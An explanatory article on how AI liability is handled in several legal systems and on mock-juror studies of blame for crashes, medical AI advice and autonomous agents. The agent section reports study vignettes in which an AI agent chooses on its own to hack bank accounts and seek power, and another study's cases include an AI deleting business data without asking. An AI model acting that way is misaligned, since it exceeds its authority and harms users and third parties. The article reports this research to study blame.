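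The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform in England and Wales, warned in a July 2025 discussion paper that autonomous systems could leave victims with nobody to hold liable. It raised the possibility of granting some AI systems legal personality in response, but did not recommend doing so. The commission is also reviewing the 1987 act, partly because of software and AI.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers, was more confident in existing law. In a draft legal statement published for comment in January 2026, it concluded that an AI system cannot itself be liable and that ordinary principles, including negligence, can identify the people and companies who are. That may describe the law correctly, but proving what a developer should have done differently could still cost more than many claims are worth.

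Under a 2018 act of the UK Parliament, when an approved self-driving car causes a crash while driving itself, the car's insurer pays the victim, so the victim does not have to argue about who was in control. The insurer can then pursue the manufacturer.

Northern Ireland's law will differ from that in the rest of the UK. The trading rules agreed after Brexit require Northern Ireland to implement the EU directive by 9 December, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. If the same chatbot injured people in Belfast and Liverpool, only the person in Liverpool might have to prove that its developer was careless.

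### Must the victim prove carelessness?

Suppose the person who ate a poisonous mushroom after a chatbot called it edible sued the developer in each of the four systems.

| System | Must the victim prove carelessness? | The developer's best argument |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, under the new directive | No, if the court treats the answer as a software defect | The answer was information, not a product |
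| China | Yes, on the Hangzhou court's reasoning | It gave warnings and took reasonable steps to improve accuracy |
| United Kingdom, except Northern Ireland | Probably | It took reasonable care |
| United States | Not necessarily, if the court treats the chatbot as a product | The claim targets ideas or speech |

The four systems would differ less if the company had sold the same software inside a handheld mushroom scanner, because all of them have some form of strict liability for defective physical goods.

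## Does calling AI a tool change whom people blame?

A company that calls its AI system a tool is asking jurors to blame the person who used it. Experiments suggest that jurors are most likely to do so when a person and a machine share control and both make mistakes, and less likely when the system chose the harmful step by itself. In the experiments below, researchers varied what the person and the system did. None of the experiments changed only the word "tool", so the results concern the facts behind the defense more than the label.

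### When the driver and the car both make mistakes

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked 786 US residents about cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct mistakes, and either driver could be a person or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

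When only the second driver made a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a person (87) or a machine (84). The results changed when the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in.

| Main driver | Second driver | Blame on the person | Blame on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Person, as with Tesla's Autopilot | 73 | 57 |
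| Person | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Machine | No person driving | 68 for each machine |

Participants blamed the machine 11 to 15 points less when a person shared control, although the machine behaved the same way in each case. They rated people and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain the difference.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the published version of their paper, which covers five studies, Awad and Levine (2020) estimate that people blamed the human driver about 17 points more than the machine driver in each of the first two studies when both erred. The gap was only 2.6 points in the fifth and largest study, which had 2,000 participants.

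The researchers conclude that juries might go too easy on carmakers and that federal safety rules may be necessary. That conclusion goes a step beyond the data, because some participants rated the car and others rated its manufacturer, and the researchers did not analyze the two separately. A juror might think the driver behaved worse than the computer and still want the company to pay.

In an experiment by Niek Beckers and colleagues, participants also blamed the driver most, though they recognized that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash (TU Delft, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*).

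### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses "moral crumple zone" for the nearest operator, who takes the blame when an automated system fails despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's good reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news reports blamed human error, though managers had ignored recurring faults and the control room was badly designed.

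Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot shut off, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake, the warning started again. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on its aircraft.

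In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software misidentified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver had been looking down. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, and prosecutors later brought no charges against the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

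Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made mistakes, but argues that other people had made those mistakes likely by how they designed the controls or by expecting someone to take over suddenly after hours of watching a machine. An employee who must approve a program's recommendations without time to check them is in a similar position.

People do not always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about the accidents. This suggests that companies can more easily blame the user soon after an accident, before anyone has examined the software.

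Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they do not show how common the pattern is. Elish's discussion of them also deals more with press coverage and public opinion than with court judgments.

### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

In the advice-only form of the tool defense, the company says a professional made the decision. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how potential jurors would judge that professional. They recruited 2,000 US adults and analyzed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read about a doctor who consulted an AI system on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from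 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults.

| AI advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | Original rating | Rating in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
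| Nonstandard | Followed | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In the original experiment, participants rated either dose, standard or nonstandard, 1.22 points higher if the AI system had recommended it. In the repeat, the gap was 0.42 for both doses. Agreeing with the software still protected the doctor, but only about a third as much. Attitudes may have changed, or the slightly different wording of the question may have mattered.

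Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. These doctors rated a colleague who followed the software's standard advice at 6.03 and one who rejected it at 5.31, so medical training did not remove the preference for following the software.

Radiologists face a similar risk. In a 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*, participants were more likely to hold a radiologist legally responsible for missing an abnormality on a scan if an AI system had detected it, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* The effect was weaker when the researchers told participants how often the system was wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that the experiment had more than 1,300 participants and quotes the lead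 author, Michael Bernstein, as saying that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

In a follow-up study published in 2026, mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a scan that an AI system flagged as abnormal. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found the radiologist at fault after one reading of the scan, compared with 53% after two. According to AJMC (2026), the researchers do not know whether a second reading would also reduce blame when the AI system misses the problem.

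Participants in these experiments answered questions about the doctor but not about the software's maker, so the results cannot show whether blame shifts from one to the other. They do show a difficulty with the advice-only defense, because the doctors whose independent judgment a developer relies on take a legal risk when they disagree with its product.

### Agents that choose their own methods

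A doctor or driver at least has a chance to correct the machine. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 people in the UK and the US one of three versions of a story in which an AI agent hacked hundreds of bank accounts. The versions differed in how much the agent decided for itself. Participants rated the user and the AI system separately, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

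| What the user asked for | What the agent decided | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from hacking bank accounts | How to carry out the hack | 87 | 47 |
| Money, quickly | To hack bank accounts | 50 | 74 |
| Neither money nor hacking | To seek power, and to hack for money | 49 | 73 |

Blame on the user fell by 37 points when the agent chose the crime, and hardly changed further when the agent also chose the goal. A developer that blames the user may therefore find it much easier to persuade jurors if the user ordered the harmful act than if the user gave a harmless instruction.

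The same researchers then swapped the roles, so that an AI system asked for money and a person decided to hack the bank. Participants gave that person 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for the AI agent that had made the same choice.

In another experiment with about 160 people, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story. When the user had ordered the hack, the average blame was 88 for the user, 78 for the developer and 49 for the AI system. When the agent had chosen the crime on its own, people blamed the user less, but the developer's rating did not differ significantly.

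But the developer was careless in both versions. In one it released the system after tests had revealed the danger, and in the other it tested too little. The experiment therefore does not show how people would judge a careful developer whose agent did something unexpected. Mentioning the developer also lowered the user's ratings, which gives a plaintiff a reason to keep the jury focused on the company's own decisions.

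### When the AI system cannot take the blame

A court cannot order an AI system to pay, and California's AB 316 stops companies from arguing in their defense that it acted autonomously. Some jurors may blame the system anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, studied what happens to that blame. They taught 199 Americans basic rules of legal fault and gave each person two of four cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that supplied the AI system, its user and the system itself. The researchers then told them that the system could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

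At first, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. One participant assigned it 65% of the fault for deleting data without asking, and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

Three people who judged the manuscript case began with the same division: 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI system. They then moved the system's share in different ways. If the loss were $100,000 and each party paid only its own share, their second answers would have these results:

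| What the participant did | Company pays | User pays | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the system's whole share to the company | $55,000 | $35,000 | $10,000 |
| Increased everyone's share in proportion | $47,000 | $41,000 | $12,000 |
| Moved blame from the company to the others | $30,000 | $45,000 | $25,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the victim or user takes on some of the AI system's share of the blame. Measured against the first row, this happened in 73% of the judgments that had blamed the system, but that figure is based on the assumption that the company should take on the system's entire share. Measured against the second row, it happened in 27%, or 26 of the 95 judgments for which the researchers could make that comparison. There was no comparison group that answered the same questions twice, so some people may have changed their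 minds for other reasons.

Even the lower figure matters for laws like AB 316, because jurors who are told they cannot blame the machine may not blame the company instead. A plaintiff's lawyer still has to explain which of the company's decisions caused the harm.

The evidence is less clear on whether people are blamed less when an AI system is more humanlike. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo, which found that people who see an AI system as having a mind blame it more and hold the human less accountable. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming the system and believing that AI can plan or feel, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.11 that may be due to chance. But they measured those beliefs about the AI systems participants used in daily life, not the ones in the cases. A better test would describe the same chatbot as a companion to one group and as software to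 another, then ask both groups what its developer should pay.

### From blame ratings to verdicts

Most participants in these experiments read a short story in which the facts were already settled. At a trial, the parties and their expert witnesses would dispute what the system did and whether a safer design was possible. Jurors would also hear the judge's instructions and deliberate together, whereas the participants answered alone. The experiments are therefore better evidence of jurors' first reactions than of verdicts.

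Blaming someone is also different from making them pay. Participants in the driver and agent studies could give everyone high ratings, while a jury that divides fault has to make the shares add up to 100%. In earlier research that Nguyen and colleagues describe, people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. Interviews and experiments with jurors have also found that they hold companies to a higher standard than individuals, though they can be suspicious of injured people too.

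Jurors may adjust their findings if they know how those findings affect damages. Nguyen and colleagues showed participants how the percentages of fault they assigned would translate into damages. Some learned of a rule under which a victim who is 50% at fault recovers nothing, and one participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% while repeating almost the same explanation. But only 10 of 258 judgments under this and similar rules crossed the line that decided who would pay.

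The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, which is roughly consistent with the results of the driving experiments. But most of the damages it awarded against Tesla were punitive, and none of these experiments covered punitive damages.
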